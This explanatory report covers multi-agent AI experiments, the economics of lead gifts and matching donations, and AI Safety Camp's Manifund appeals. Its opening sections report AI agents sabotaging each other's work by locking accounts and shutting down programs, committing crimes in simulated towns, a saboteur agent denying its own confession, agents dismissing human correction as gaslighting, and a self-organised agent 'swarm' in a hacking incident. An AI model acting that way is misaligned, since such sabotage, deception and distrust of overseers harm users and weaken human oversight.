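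The models had no labels, so this seems to contradict the result for unlabelled groups. But a preference of 8 points might be too weak to produce visible cliques, and Murphy's players included much stronger models. The models also didn't need to recognise each other to show this preference, because two models from one company may have had similar training and find the same speeches persuasive. The game can't show whether exact copies support each other, because the same model never plays twice in one game.

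Exact copies don't always cooperate. For Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers told three copies of one Claude model to translate the same software, each into a different programming language. At first, no copy knew about the others. Copies of every model tested assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They then sabotaged each other's work by locking accounts and writing programs that repeatedly shut down the other copies' programs. Across 120 runs per model, 98% of Claude Mythos 5's runs ended in a truce, whereas most of Sonnet 4.6's and Opus 4.6's ended by force or never settled.

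Anthropic's experiments also suggest why copies can look like a single agent. When 30 agents began building a game at the same time, 18 chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their version of the code. In a writing exercise with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Members of Act I who saw two Opus characters come up with the same odd idea could easily have taken it as a sign of a shared mind.

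The nearest parallel to the collective identity that ampdot described comes from a real hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Del Giudice and colleagues report that about 700 of some 1,200 separately launched agents organised themselves on a shared message board, and Soffer and colleagues add that the agents called themselves "the swarm" or "the collective". This makes ampdot's report more believable, but a shared task and message board could produce that language even among agents that knew nothing about each other's models.

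### Agents in shared spaces

Act I mixed people and models in one chat, so it was hard to tell what the models did unprompted. Other projects where many agents share a space have dealt with this by excluding people, recording what people did, or trying to detect human involvement afterwards.

Nobody intervenes during a game of Agent Island, and all the players follow the same rules against randomly chosen opponents, so a difference between models is unlikely to come from someone coaching one of them. But the rules encourage persuasion and betrayal, so the game shows how well models manipulate each other when encouraged to, not whether they would do so without encouragement. Murphy also warned in the Manifund proposal for *Agent Island* that agents might behave differently if they realised they were being tested.

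Emergence, a startup that sells AI to businesses, also left its agents alone. It built five copies of a simulated town, each with ten agents, and planned to run them for 15 days. Four towns used a single model each and the fifth mixed them, but all had the same laws and tools. As Angelo (2026) reports in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, the Claude Sonnet 4.6 town had no crime and kept its whole population. The GPT-5-mini town had two crimes but lasted only seven days, because its agents neglected their own survival. Gemini 3 Flash agents committed 683 crimes, and Grok 4.1 Fast agents committed 183 before dying out within four days. Both of those towns averaged roughly 46 crimes a day.

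Emergence's researchers also told Shaastra, for *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), that Claude agents were honest in their own town but behaved differently in the mixed one. Deepak Akkil, who built the towns, said that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crime spreads in the same way. This sounds much like Act I's first claim, but it also weakens the comparison between models. If one act can lead to many others, the ten agents in a town don't count as ten independent tests, and a single theft on the first day could shape the whole town. Emergence ran each town only once.

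The AI Village, which AI Digest runs with some funding through Manifund, is more like Act I. Its agents share a group chat, and each has its own computer and memory file. They work towards a common goal for one to three weeks, and sometimes choose their own goals. Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, writes in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that it began with four agents working two hours a day and now has 27 working eight hours. Kozobarich calls it a field site, not a controlled experiment.

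Because people set many of the goals and sometimes step in, an observer has to check the record to see what started each event. In one game, the rules required any agent that rolled a one to sabotage the work in secret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 admitted in the public chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. The rules explain this denial more easily than they explain why other agents came to doubt the timestamped log, or why the agent that first spotted the confession apologised for spreading unverified information.

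People had even less to do with another episode, in which the agents invented a document and spent a day looking for it. When people told them it didn't exist, the agents took the correction for gaslighting, and one later recorded the incident as a moment when they had trusted their shared experience over those in authority. Kozobarich also saw that when one agent announced it was finishing for the day, others did the same.

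In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email, lasting memories, Discord access and the ability to run commands on a computer. The researchers made ordinary requests and also tried to make the agents misbehave, so the failures show more about what people can get agents to do than about what agents do unasked. In one case that Kozobarich describes, two agents correctly rejected an impostor, but both had relied on the same possibly compromised sign of identity and treated their agreement as a second check.

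People were secretly involved in Moltbook, an internet forum supposedly reserved for AI agents. It opened in January 2026 and became famous within days for agents that founded a religion and declared humanity obsolete. But a security flaw let people post as any agent. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of the agents' activity to look for human involvement. The software behind the agents activates them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, but a person can prompt an agent at any time.

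Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2. One with gaps of 30 minutes, 30 minutes, 1 hour and 14 hours has the same average gap but scores well above 1. Li treated scores below 0.5 as signs of an agent acting alone and scores above 1 as signs of human prompting. Of the 7,807 agents with enough posts, 27% scored below 0.5 and 37% scored above 1.

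None of the six viral episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Three began with agents that posted irregularly, one had a mixed pattern, and two had too few posts to classify. Li concludes that people overwhelmingly drove the viral stories, which is a little strong when the timing suggests human involvement in only three of six cases. An unreliable server could also make posts irregular. But a 44-hour shutdown provided a useful check, because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterward. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 88% had irregular timing, compared with 37% overall, as one would expect if people were paying close attention to those agents.

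Li's method wouldn't work on Act I, because the models answered people in a live chat and had no regular schedule to disturb. But Act I's most popular Twitter posts raise the same suspicion as Moltbook's, since people chose which models took part, talked to them for hours and picked the excerpts.

### What informal and controlled studies can each do

Informal observers can describe a behaviour much sooner than a paper does. Ampdot described models taking on each other's personalities in August 2024, 15 months before *Echoing* appeared. Informal observation can also last longer. The AI Village had been running for 435 days by June 2026, according to Shaastra, while Del Giudice and colleagues stopped their games after 20 or 30 rounds. Agents need more time than that to summarise a false memory, pass it on and eventually treat it as history.

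Ampdot's case for Act I on Manifund was that open conversation brings out behaviour that is hard to produce in a laboratory. The controlled studies do lack that openness. Hu and Qu's models read scripted opinions rather than talking with real peers, and Soffer and colleagues chose questions with one correct answer.

Informal studies can't estimate how often something happens unless someone also records the times when it didn't. Suppose that members of a server save ten transcripts in which one model's refusal seems to spread to another. Those ten could be half of 20 refusals or 0.5% of 2,000, and the saved transcripts would look the same. Transcripts can't establish the cause either. To separate the effect of labels from that of model families, Del Giudice and colleagues had to keep the models the same and shuffle the labels.

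Cost doesn't fully explain why Act I lacked such comparisons. Murphy estimated that an early, five-player version of Agent Island would cost about $0.67 a game, so the $1,500 Act I spent on tokens each month would have paid for more than 2,200 games. The final version, with seven players and private talks, presumably cost more, but small grants could still cover it. To make such comparisons, Act I mainly needed a fixed question and a record of every conversation, which it lacked.

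An early observation is also of little use if the people who could test it never hear about it. Del Giudice and colleagues started from psychologists' work on how people favour their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. Soffer and colleagues started from classic experiments on human conformity, so both studies would probably have happened without Act I.

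## Does an early gift from a well-known backer bring in other donors?

An early gift usually brings in other donors, at least when charities ask the general public for small sums. Researchers have tested this by sending randomly chosen people different letters from a university, an environmental group, an opera house and an anti-poverty charity. They have also given money to randomly chosen projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. None of these experiments involved AI safety, where donors are fewer and often know each other.

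A lead gift is an early, visible contribution from a well-known or well-informed backer. Other donors may take it as evidence that the project is good. It also makes the funding target easier to reach and shows that giving to the project is normal. But it makes further gifts less necessary, so some people may give less than they otherwise would, an effect economists call crowding out.

### Why fundraisers announce gifts at all

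For a while, economic theory suggested that fundraisers should keep gifts secret. *Sequential Contributions to Public Goods* (Varian, 1994) showed that people can give less in total when they give in turn than when they give at the same time. Suppose Ana would give $10,000 to a line of research if nobody else gave, and Ben would give $6,000. If they give at the same time, Ana gives $10,000 and Ben, expecting this, gives nothing. If Ana goes first and Ben sees what she does, she can give nothing and leave him to give $6,000. Her $10,000 would replace Ben's gift, so it would add only $4,000 to the research. She holds back unless that extra $4,000 of research is worth $10,000 to her.

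This works only if Ana cannot give again. *The informational value of sequential fundraising* (Vesterlund, 2002) points out that charities rarely refuse a second gift. If Ben expects Ana to add more later, he won't step in, and the total is the same as if nobody had announced anything.

Fundraisers are keen to announce gifts. Vesterlund describes a 20-hour telethon that raised an average of $771 an hour when presenters read out names and pledges, and $412 an hour when local performers appeared and there were no announcements. The chairman of Johns Hopkins University's trustees said the university asks donors to let it publicise their gifts because "fundamentally we are all followers."

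In 1998, the economist James Andreoni proposed that an early gift can bring in other donors when a project has a minimum funding target. Suppose that a study needs $20,000, would be worthless with any less, and has several possible donors who would each give up to $5,000. If nobody else is giving, no single donor can fund the study alone, so everyone may give nothing. If a backer first gives $16,000, any one of them can supply the remaining $4,000.

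Vesterlund's explanation is that a large early gift signals quality. In her model, a project is equally likely to be valuable or worthless, and the first of two donors can pay to find out which. If she then makes a substantial gift, the second donor can infer that the project is valuable without investigating it. A good project can even raise more this way than if both donors had known from the start that it was good. In that case the first donor could give little and leave the rest to the second, but when the second relies on her gift as evidence, a small one would make the project look bad. Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2003), in *After You*, similarly found that followers copy the leader, and that leaders consider this when deciding whether to give.

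### How much a gift should change a donor's mind

Suppose a donor thinks a project has a 30% chance of being good. She knows a backer who funds 60% of the good projects he considers and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 100 such projects, he funds 18 of the 30 good ones and 7 of the 70 bad ones. So 18 of the 25 projects he funds are good, and his gift should raise her estimate to 72%.

If the donor learns that the backer considered the project and refused it, her estimate that it is good should drop to 16%, because only 12 of the 75 projects he refuses are good. Donors to AI Safety Camp similarly had to work out what it meant when large funders held back. The lack of a gift is weaker evidence than a refusal, because the backer may never have looked at the project. If he looks at only a fifth of all projects, and she doesn't know whether he has seen this one, her estimate should fall only from 30%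 to 28%.

A gift from a careless backer raises her estimate less. Suppose he looks closely at only half of the projects and funds a quarter of the rest at random. He still funds 25 out of 100, but now about half of those are bad, so his gift raises her estimate only to 51%. If he looked closely at none of the projects, her estimate would stay at 30%.

The size of a gift matters too. A backer who wants others to give has a reason to exaggerate how good a project is, and a small gift is a cheap way to do it. *Matched Fundraising* (Huck and Rasul, 2010) cites later work by Andreoni suggesting that a lead gift has to be extraordinarily large to be convincing. Small gifts can also have other motives. Neel Nanda gave Lightcone Infrastructure $50 as thanks for past work, so a donor who noticed only his name would have misread his reason for giving.

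If a second backer makes up his own mind and is as good a judge as the first, his gift raises the donor's estimate from 72% to 94%. If he just copied the first backer, the estimate should stay at 72%. Both cases look the same in a list of donors, so someone who assumes that every name is a separate judgement will become far too confident.

Donors can keep copying a backer even when they are all being sensible. Suppose people give whenever they think a project is more likely to be good than bad. One donor reads the proposal, judges it as accurately as the backer would, and doesn't like it. On her own, she would put the chance that the project is good at 16%. Taking the backer's gift into account, she puts it at 53%, so she gives. She would also have given if she had liked the proposal, so the next donor learns nothing from her gift. That donor is in the same position as she was, and so is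 everyone after that. Seven of the backer's 25 projects are bad, but they attract as many followers as the good ones.

Economists call it an information cascade when donors follow earlier donors instead of their own judgment. According to a Grantome summary of Vesterlund's research, cascades are likely when donors have only rough private impressions of a charity's quality. Manifund publishes regrantors' reasons, which can help donors check whether a regrantor examined the plan or mostly relied on someone else's opinion.

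### Money already raised

In *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (2002), List and Lucking-Reiley tested the theory in a real appeal. In late 1999 they wrote to 3,000 households in central Florida on behalf of a new environmental policy centre at a local university. The households all had incomes above $70,000 and had given to charity before. The researchers split them into six groups of 500 and asked each group to help buy a separate $3,000 computer. They told each group that the centre already had 10%, 33% or 67% of the money, and promised half the groups a refund if their group missed its target. The table combines the groups with and without refunds, so each row covers 1,000 households and two computers.

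| Already raised for each computer | Households that gave | Average gift | Total given |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $300 (10%) | 3.7% | $16 | $581 |
| $1,000 (33%) | 6.4% | $26 | $1,668 |
| $2,000 (67%) | 8.2% | $40 | $3,260 |

More early money brought in more donors and larger gifts. The effect was similar whether or not the letter promised a refund, which is a problem for Andreoni's explanation. A refund already protects donors from paying towards a computer the centre can't afford, so they shouldn't need early money to reassure them. Giving also rose steadily, whereas Andreoni's theory predicts a jump from nothing to the full target. List and Lucking-Reiley thought Vesterlund's explanation was more promising. However, the letters didn't name the source of the early money, so donors could learn from it at most that somebody had thought the centre worth supporting.

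Raising the early money from 10% to 67% of the target took an extra $3,400 for the two computers and brought in an extra $2,679 from other donors, or about 79 cents for each dollar. A backer who planned to give anyway would be pleased with that, but a charity couldn't profit by providing the early money itself. List and Lucking-Reiley also expected the effect to reverse as early money approached the whole target.

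The refund results are relevant to anyone who sets a minimum on Manifund. Refunds increased donations by 21%, mainly because people gave larger amounts. But two of the three groups with refunds missed their targets, and the centre had to return their money. It kept $1,775 from the groups with refunds, compared with $2,492 from the groups without them.

Rondeau and List (2008), in *Matching and Challenge Gifts to Charity*, helped separate the effect of a known gift from the effect of a closer fundraising target. In 2004 they sent four versions of a letter to 3,000 Sierra Club supporters in British Columbia, 750 per version. The club wanted to bring environmental education to another 200 children and promised refunds if it couldn't.

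| What the letter told supporters | Donors | Average gift | Total given |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The club needs $5,000 | 30 | $45.83 | $1,375 |
| The club needs $2,500 | 34 | $27.79 | $945 |
| The club needs $5,000 and a donor has given $2,500 | 37 | $43.78 | $1,620 |
| The club needs $5,000 and a donor will match the first $2,500 | 36 | $34.31 | about $1,235 |

When supporters had $2,500 left to raise, mentioning a donor's $2,500 gift brought in 71% more money than leaving it out. Lowering the target from $5,000 to $2,500 without mentioning a gift made people give less, perhaps because they thought a higher target meant a more valuable programme. But the announced gift attracted only seven more donors than the plain $5,000 appeal, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and no group reached its target.

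### Lead gifts and matching

A backer can give money outright or use it to match other people's gifts. Huck and Rasul compared these options in 2006, working with the Bavarian State Opera. The study covered 14,000 people who had bought tickets in the previous year and received a letter about a project that introduces disadvantaged children to opera. Some letters didn't mention a lead donor. Others stated that an anonymous donor would give €60,000, or that this donor would add 50 cents or one euro to every euro given, up to €60,000.

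| Letter | Average gift | Gift plus match |
|---|---:|---:|
| No lead donor | €74 | €74 |
| Lead gift of €60,000 | €132 | €132 |
| Match of 50 cents per euro | €101 | €151 |
| Match of one euro per euro | €92 | €185 |

Announcing the lead gift raised the average gift by nearly 80% but didn't change the share of people who gave. Matching seemed to attract slightly more donors (about 4.2% of recipients, compared with 3.5% for the lead gift), though this difference could be due to chance. Sending 1,000 letters would have raised about €4,600 with a lead gift and €3,900 with a one-for-one match, not counting the backer's money.

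Matching can reduce people's own gifts because it lets them achieve as much for less. Someone who wants the opera project to have €130 can give €65 and let the backer supply the rest. Most people didn't cut back that far, so the project received more per gift once the match was included. But in the letter announcing an outright lead gift, the backer's €60,000 didn't depend on what others gave. Huck and Rasul concluded that a charity free to choose how to use a lead gift should announce it rather than offer a match. If the backer insists on matching, the charity is still better off accepting.

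Wider reviews seem more favourable to matching. *Matching Schemes and Public Goods* (Epperson and Reif, 2017) found that a match usually increases the total without reducing people's own gifts, though the results depend on the setting. Huck and Rasul's results fit with this if the comparison is an appeal with no lead donor, because opera-goers gave more with a match than they did in that case. Matching looks worse only when compared with an outright lead gift. *The effect of seed money and matching gifts in fundraising* (Saboury, Krasteva and Palma, 2022) also describes earlier experiments as giving weak support to the theory that matching should raise more than seed money.

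The answer may depend on how rich the donors are. *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match*, Huck's overview of later work, describes an experiment with 185,000 people in Kyrgyzstan, where matching raised giving by 37%. Huck attributes this to poor donors being much more sensitive to price. An AI company employee probably has more in common with the Munich opera-goers, but a student with $50 might respond more to a match.

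Matching may also make giving seem normal. In a survey experiment with a representative sample of the Dutch population, *When and Why Matches Are More Effective Subsidies than Rebates* (2015) found that matches attracted more donors partly because people expected others to join in.

### When the backer has a name

The opera's donor was anonymous, so people could learn only that someone rich supported the project. *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations* (Karlan and List, 2020) tests the effect of naming a famous donor. In December 2009, the anti-poverty charity TechnoServe wrote to 61,466 people who had given to other charities but never to TechnoServe. Every letter offered to match each $1 donated with $2. Half named the Gates Foundation as the matching donor, and half said the donor was anonymous.

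Naming the Gates Foundation increased the share of people who gave from 0.84% to 1.06%, and the money raised per letter from 31 to 44 cents. The effect was about five times larger among people who had given to anti-poverty charities that the foundation supported. The name made no clear difference among donors from other charities. Karlan and List suggest that people who know the field are more likely to recognise the foundation as a serious judge of anti-poverty work. In a separate national survey, donors to poverty charities were more familiar with the causes the foundation supports.

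People who received the Gates letter were also more likely to give after the first three months, over a period of about seven years. The letter may have had a lasting effect on what they thought of TechnoServe, but people who have given once may also be easier to persuade again.

Other evidence for the quality explanation is mixed. Karlan and List told some Americans that the Gates Foundation was one of TechnoServe's largest donors. The share who rated the charity "very good" or "excellent" was about seven percentage points higher than among people who heard nothing about a large donor, but the average score on a five-point scale barely changed. The effect also disappeared when they said that the foundation had researched TechnoServe before giving. If the foundation's name raised ratings because it implied careful research, mentioning the research shouldn't have removed the effect.

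In another test on the website Charity Navigator, a list of child nutrition charities raised about twice as much per visitor when the menu described it as the Gates Foundation's choice. But only about 80 of more than a million visitors gave anything, so a few large gifts could have produced the difference.

### Gifts chosen at random

The strongest evidence that donors follow each other comes from gifts made at random, which reflected no judgement of the projects. For *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics*, van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (2014) took 200 new, unfunded Kickstarter projects and gave money to a random 100 of them. *Success Breeds Success up to a Point* (Healy, 2014) reports that 70% of the funded projects attracted at least one more donor, compared with 39% of the others. The funded projects received an average of 2.49 further donations, compared with 1.11 for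 the others.

The researchers then tried gifts of different sizes on projects seeking up to $5,000. Of the projects that received nothing from them, 32% attracted a donor. The share rose to 74% when one donor gave 1% of the goal, and to 87% when four donors gave 4% between them. The difference between 74% and 87% could have been due to chance.

Even the larger gifts were at most $200, so they barely brought projects closer to their funding targets. Other donors must have reacted to the fact that someone had given, whether they took it as evidence of quality or just didn't want to go first. This supports Sasha Cooper's reason for spreading small gifts widely during EA Community Choice. But a project can attract one more donor and still fall far short of its funding goal.

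The same team found that random ratings on a review site and random awards to Wikipedia editors had lasting effects. However, *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (Van De Rijt, Akin and colleagues, 2016) notes that early signatures had no significant effect on 200 online petitions, perhaps because the sample was too small.

A campaign can still succeed after a slow start. In data from another crowdfunding site, Crosetto and Regner (2018) found signs of information cascades in the first tenth of the funding period. But 55% of the projects that eventually succeeded weren't on track three-quarters of the way through their funding period.

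Support slows once a project reaches its goal. UCLA Anderson Review describes research by Dai and Zhang on Kickstarter, where projects typically took 2.39 times as long to go from 100% to 105% of their goal as from 95% to 100%. In categories where backers were more strongly motivated to help, the ratio was 2.92. Donors to AI safety research are mostly trying to help, so they may be especially quick to move on once a project is funded. Austin Chen's advice that Act I raise its goal was a sensible way to avoid this slowdown.

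### Waiting for someone else to go first

If early gifts reveal quality, each donor would prefer that someone else give first. Lightspeed Grants, a programme run by Lightcone Infrastructure and funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, calls this "donor-chicken". Funders wait to see whether others will pay, and the project can't plan in the meantime. Even a small experiment can take months to go from idea to start.

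Each funder can have good reason to wait for the other to pay, even if waiting is bad for both. Suppose two funders each think a $60,000 project is worth $100,000. If one pays, that funder gains a net $40,000 and the other gains $100,000. If both wait a month, there is a 20% chance that the researcher takes another job. Each funder still does better by waiting if the other has more than about a 12% chance of paying that month. If each pays with that probability every month, the project has only about a 59% chance of ever being funded, even though both funders want it to go ahead.

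A funder may also wait to see what better-informed donors do. In Potters and colleagues' model, donors who don't know a project's value either give at the same time as those who do or let them go first. Waiting works well if everyone agrees on who the expert is. In AI safety, two funders may each think the other knows more about a project, so each waits for the other's opinion and neither gives one.

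A minimum funding requirement removes the risk of paying for an unfinished study, but donors may still be tempted to let others pay. A deadline for matched donations pushes small donors to decide, but it doesn't stop the backer from delaying the offer to match.

Lightspeed Grants instead used the S-process, in which several funders decide together. Evaluators state how much each extra dollar to each project is worth, and each funder chooses how much money each evaluator should direct. The system then calculates what each evaluator would fund if acting alone. If four evaluators would each give the same $1,000 to a project, each pays $250 and gets $750 back for their next choice. These steps repeat until almost nothing is left to refund.

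Funders in the S-process no longer have to guess what the others will do, and they don't pay for the same thing twice. But an evaluator who expected three others to support the project could still be tempted to leave it out and save the last $250.

Lightspeed Grants offered a reply within 14 days to applicants who couldn't wait for the full round. It let people with budgets for speculation grants, which are early grants made by one person, fund applications immediately. Each person's budget would later be increased or cut based on how much good the full round's evaluators judged their grants to have done. Unlike ordinary giving, which mostly rewards waiting, this rewards people for making good grants early.

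### From opera-goers to expert donors

Many donors to AI safety can judge a project in depth, which few of the people who received letters from the opera or TechnoServe could have done. If an expert has read a proposal and thinks it is 90% likely to be good, a gift from the backer in the earlier example would raise her estimate only to 98%, whereas a donor who started at 30% would go to 72%. Such a gift should therefore matter most to people who know the field well enough to recognise the backer but can't assess the project themselves.

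Karlan and List's results suggest that such people respond to a well-known backer's gift, and that the backer's name has the most influence within the backer's own field. Nanda's support should therefore sway donors more for an interpretability project than for a fellowship for bloggers, at least if they know what he works on.

Personal connections affect how much other donors can learn from a gift. A backer who taught the applicant, as Nanda did in the chain-of-thought case, knows things that aren't in the proposal but may also judge the applicant too generously. If five donors all heard about a project from the same friend, a sixth can learn little more from their five gifts than from one.

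Crowding out is probably stronger on Manifund than it was at the opera. The opera made clear in its letter that it could always use more money to run another workshop, but an independent researcher who needs $11,000 for a month has much less use for money beyond that. A backer who wants others to join in should leave part of the request unfunded, explain why the project is worth funding, and say what more money would pay for.

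No experiment in research funding has settled these questions. The campaigns that Sauermann and colleagues studied on Experiment.com are closer in subject, but nobody assigned early gifts to them at random. On Manifund, regrantors and other donors often support the same project because they are responding to the same good proposal. Comparing projects with and without famous backers would therefore exaggerate the effect of the backer's name.

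The experiments also counted gifts to one charity but not what people gave elsewhere. This could matter a great deal in a small field, where a lead gift may mostly move money between projects, as Open Philanthropy's match in 2023 probably did.

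## What happened to AI Safety Camp when large funders held back?

AI Safety Camp survived. Its organisers made three public appeals on Manifund between late 2023 and early 2026, and all three reached their minimum funding. But each would have fallen short without one or two large gifts.

The camp puts newcomers into research teams and runs online for three months at a time. The organisers select project leads from people who apply with a research idea, and each lead then interviews applicants and chooses a team. Participants can fit the work around a degree or a job. By late 2023, 251 people had taken part in eight editions, according to Manifund's *10th edition of AI Safety Camp*.

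Grants, including some from FTX, had paid for much of this. After FTX collapsed, the organisers set aside $255,000 in case they had to give it back. In June 2023 they froze a year's worth of salary for three staff. One left, and the other two, Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors, ran the ninth edition as volunteers. They still had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but it was only for participants' stipends.

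### Three appeals

Ellen's Manifund account lists every gift to the three appeals.

| Edition | Minimum | Goal | Deadline | Raised | Gifts |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 10th | $28,000 | $313,000 (full budget) | Early 2024, after a two-week extension | $68,463 | 35 |
| 11th | $15,000 | $300,000 | 1 February 2025 | $45,185 | 25 |
| 12th | $20,000 | $90,000 | 6 March 2026 | $40,290 | 5 |

In January 2024, Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors warned in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that they wouldn't run a tenth edition without funding. Five donors had pledged $7,000 on Manifund, $21,000 short of the $28,000 minimum. With the minimum, the organisers thought they could help research leads for the first two and a half months and then let them continue on their own. A budget of $58,000 would pay two organisers for four months. The full $313,000 would pay three organisers for six months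 and give stipends to about 165 people.

Manifund extended the deadline by two weeks at the organisers' request, and the first payout was $48,257. When Austin Chen approved the grant on Manifund, he praised the organisers for drawing in many members of the effective altruism community instead of one established funder. There were many donors, but two gifts of $15,000 made up 62% of the payout. The other gifts totalled $18,257, well below the minimum.

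The tenth edition cost $189,000, including $110,000 for salaries and $76,000 for stipends, so Manifund donors paid for at most a little over a third of it. The donors kept the camp going until the organisers found other money for salaries and back pay, a few months after the appeal.

In the next appeal, *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen set out what the organisers could do with different totals. With $15,000, they would support ten projects but not run a full edition. With $40,000, they could run a full edition with 25 projects, and with $70,000 they could hire a third organiser and take 35. The full $300,000 would add stipends and allow 40 projects.

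Seventeen smaller gifts came to $7,980, about half the minimum. Gifts of $12,020 and $20,000 then brought the total to exactly $40,000. The odd amount of $12,020 suggests that the donor had calculated how much was missing. Together with savings from earlier camps, the $40,000 covered $30,500 each for Ellen and Robert Kralisch, who was taking over the research projects from Linsefors. Another $5,185 came in after that, nearly all of it in one gift. The eleventh edition ran from January to April 2026.

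By the time of the third appeal, the camp had a large funder again. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $200,000 for the camp, made up of a $90,000 ordinary grant and up to $110,000 in matching funds. A separate fundraising drive had already raised $20,000 from three donors, which left $90,000 of the matching offer. Ellen made that amount the new goal in *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*. One donor gave $40,000, and the other four gifts totaled $290. If all the gifts to the two drives qualified, the fund matched about $60,000. Roughly $50,000 of its offer would have gone unclaimed, unless donors gave through other channels before it expired.

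### Mixed signals from backers

Before the 2025 appeal, people who make speculation grants at the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given the camp $30,000, but the evaluators in the full round gave it nothing. Ellen reported that one person at the fund was "a big believer in this project". The general explanation was that the fund had about 100 projects to consider and less money was available elsewhere. A speculation grant is a fairly weak endorsement, because applicants need one to be guaranteed a place in the full round. But losing out in a crowded round is also weaker evidence against the camp than an outright rejection.

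Chen then gave $1,000 "to signal support" but said he didn't know the organisers or many past participants and was mostly relying on what he had read online. Isaak Freeman, an early donor to the first appeal, had similarly offered a seed grant "without any in-depth evaluation". These gifts showed other donors that somebody wanted the camp to continue, but they added little evidence about its quality.

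Chen also said he wasn't giving more because he was "quite confused why other donors aren't excited to fund AISC" and wondered whether the camp had got worse or was just bad at fundraising. A donor called Jason had the same question but had pledged $500 anyway, partly because of comments from former participants. He noted that his pledge would take effect only if others offered about thirty times as much, which was the intended effect of Manifund's $15,000 minimum.

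It's unclear whether Chen's gift led others to donate. Ellen doesn't name the people who gave the two largest amounts, and Chen's list of doubts could have discouraged donors as easily as his $1,000 could have encouraged them.

### Had the camp got worse?

The most informed public criticism came from Oliver Habryka, who had evaluated the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund. Habryka still felt good about the fund's grants to earlier camps, but the camp was starting to rely more on its research leads. Habryka therefore assessed the leads and teams planned for what was probably the 2023 edition. Almost none seemed exciting to Habryka, and the leads seemed much weaker than in past years. Habryka considered funding only the few promising teams, but then recommended against a grant.

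A commenter copied this assessment into the discussion of Ellen and Linsefors's 2024 post. Another commenter, Thomas Kwa, thought there was more than a 30% chance that funders had a good reason for declining. He argued that the strongest applicants would now go to MATS, and that only two of the papers the camp listed dated from 2022 or later. He also worried about Ellen's ability to recognise good research, because Ellen kept sharing theoretical writing that other alignment researchers had dismissed.

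Lucius Bushnaq, who had taken part in 2022 and given the camp €5,000, replied that the list had only eight papers since 2018, so the rate had barely fallen, and that papers had never been a good measure of the camp. He said his edition had been "fantastic" even though Ellen had shared the same kind of writing then. He added that his project from the camp had continued at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, where about four of the six people on the interpretability team were former participants.

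Linsefors argued that the camp was meant to have a lower bar than MATS. It gave a chance to people MATS would miss, and some of them later got into MATS. She also thought working on a weak project could teach newcomers more than they would learn alone. If so, Habryka could be right about the projects and the camp could still have been good value as training.

The former participants' evidence is mostly about training. Fourteen of them commented on the 2025 appeal, all positively. JJ Hepburn, who attended the third edition, long before the change that worried Habryka, estimated that the camp had sped up the move to full-time AI safety work by at least 18 months. Ariel Gil's comment is more relevant because it concerns the eighth edition, probably the one Habryka assessed. Gil's project there became the AI Standards Lab, and without it, Gil would have expected to start working in the field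 at least a year later. Marcel Mir worked on copyright and the EU's AI Act in the ninth edition and was about to join the Center for Democracy and Technology in Brussels.

These accounts show that the newer format could still start careers, but they don't show how often it did. People who got little from the camp had less reason to comment on a fundraising page. Linsefors knew of one participant in an earlier edition who regretted joining because they could have learned more in other ways.

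Even some supporters wanted tougher selection. Chris Leong, a former participant and later project lead, thought newcomers needed more help to avoid weak projects. Linsefors replied that every project already had to explain convincingly how it could reduce AI risk. The organisers seem to have become stricter since then. For the ninth edition, they rejected a fifth of proposals outside the area devoted to stopping AI. For the eleventh, Kralisch rejected 12 of 31, or 39%, according to AI Safety Camp's matching-drive page.

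Ellen thought the worst editions were the third and fourth, which the organisers had run on very little money. Ellen was burned out during one, and the pandemic forced the other online. Ellen believed more stable funding would let the organisers plan ahead and run better camps. Chen suggested that organisers might be leaving because there was no money, and funders might be staying away because organisers were leaving. But Linsefors, who was about to leave, said she was simply tired of organising and wanted to do something else.

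### The projects to stop AI

Some donors may have objected more to the camp's politics than to its quality. Ellen believes nobody can make artificial general intelligence safe, and coordinates projects that aim to slow or stop AI development. Linsefors thought a technical solution was probably possible and coordinated the other projects. Each could accept projects without the other's agreement.

Chen disliked the polarisation he associated with campaigns to stop or pause AI, and thought he might even favour building advanced AI sooner. Ellen answered that the camp had hosted only about five projects a year related to such campaigns, and about five times as many others. But Ellen didn't play down the disagreement, and volunteered another reason not to donate, that some former participants had gone to work at OpenAI and DeepMind.

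It's hard to tell how much funding this cost the camp. An evaluator for two funds had told the organisers that most of their projects, including those on stopping AI, didn't much interest him. However, an Open Philanthropy employee who had evaluated the camp later wrote that its leaders' involvement in protests hadn't been a factor in the decision not to fund it. The projects on stopping AI also attracted donors. In the 2025 matching drive, two of the three donors gave a total of $15,000 specifically for work on stopping or pausing AI. For the eleventh edition, the number of these projects doubled to ten, about a third of the total, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund came back with its largest known offer to the camp.

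### Were donors copying each other's doubts?

Chen, Jason and Kwa all treated other funders' reluctance as a possible sign that something was wrong. That was reasonable, but the evaluator who was not interested in most of the projects had assessed the camp for both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. A donor who saw that neither fund was paying could easily have counted the same doubt twice, assuming that two groups of experts had separately turned the camp down.

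In the earlier example, one refusal by a well-informed backer lowered a donor's estimate from 30% to 16%. A second refusal by an independent and equally good judge would lower it to 8%, but a second refusal by the same person shouldn't change it.

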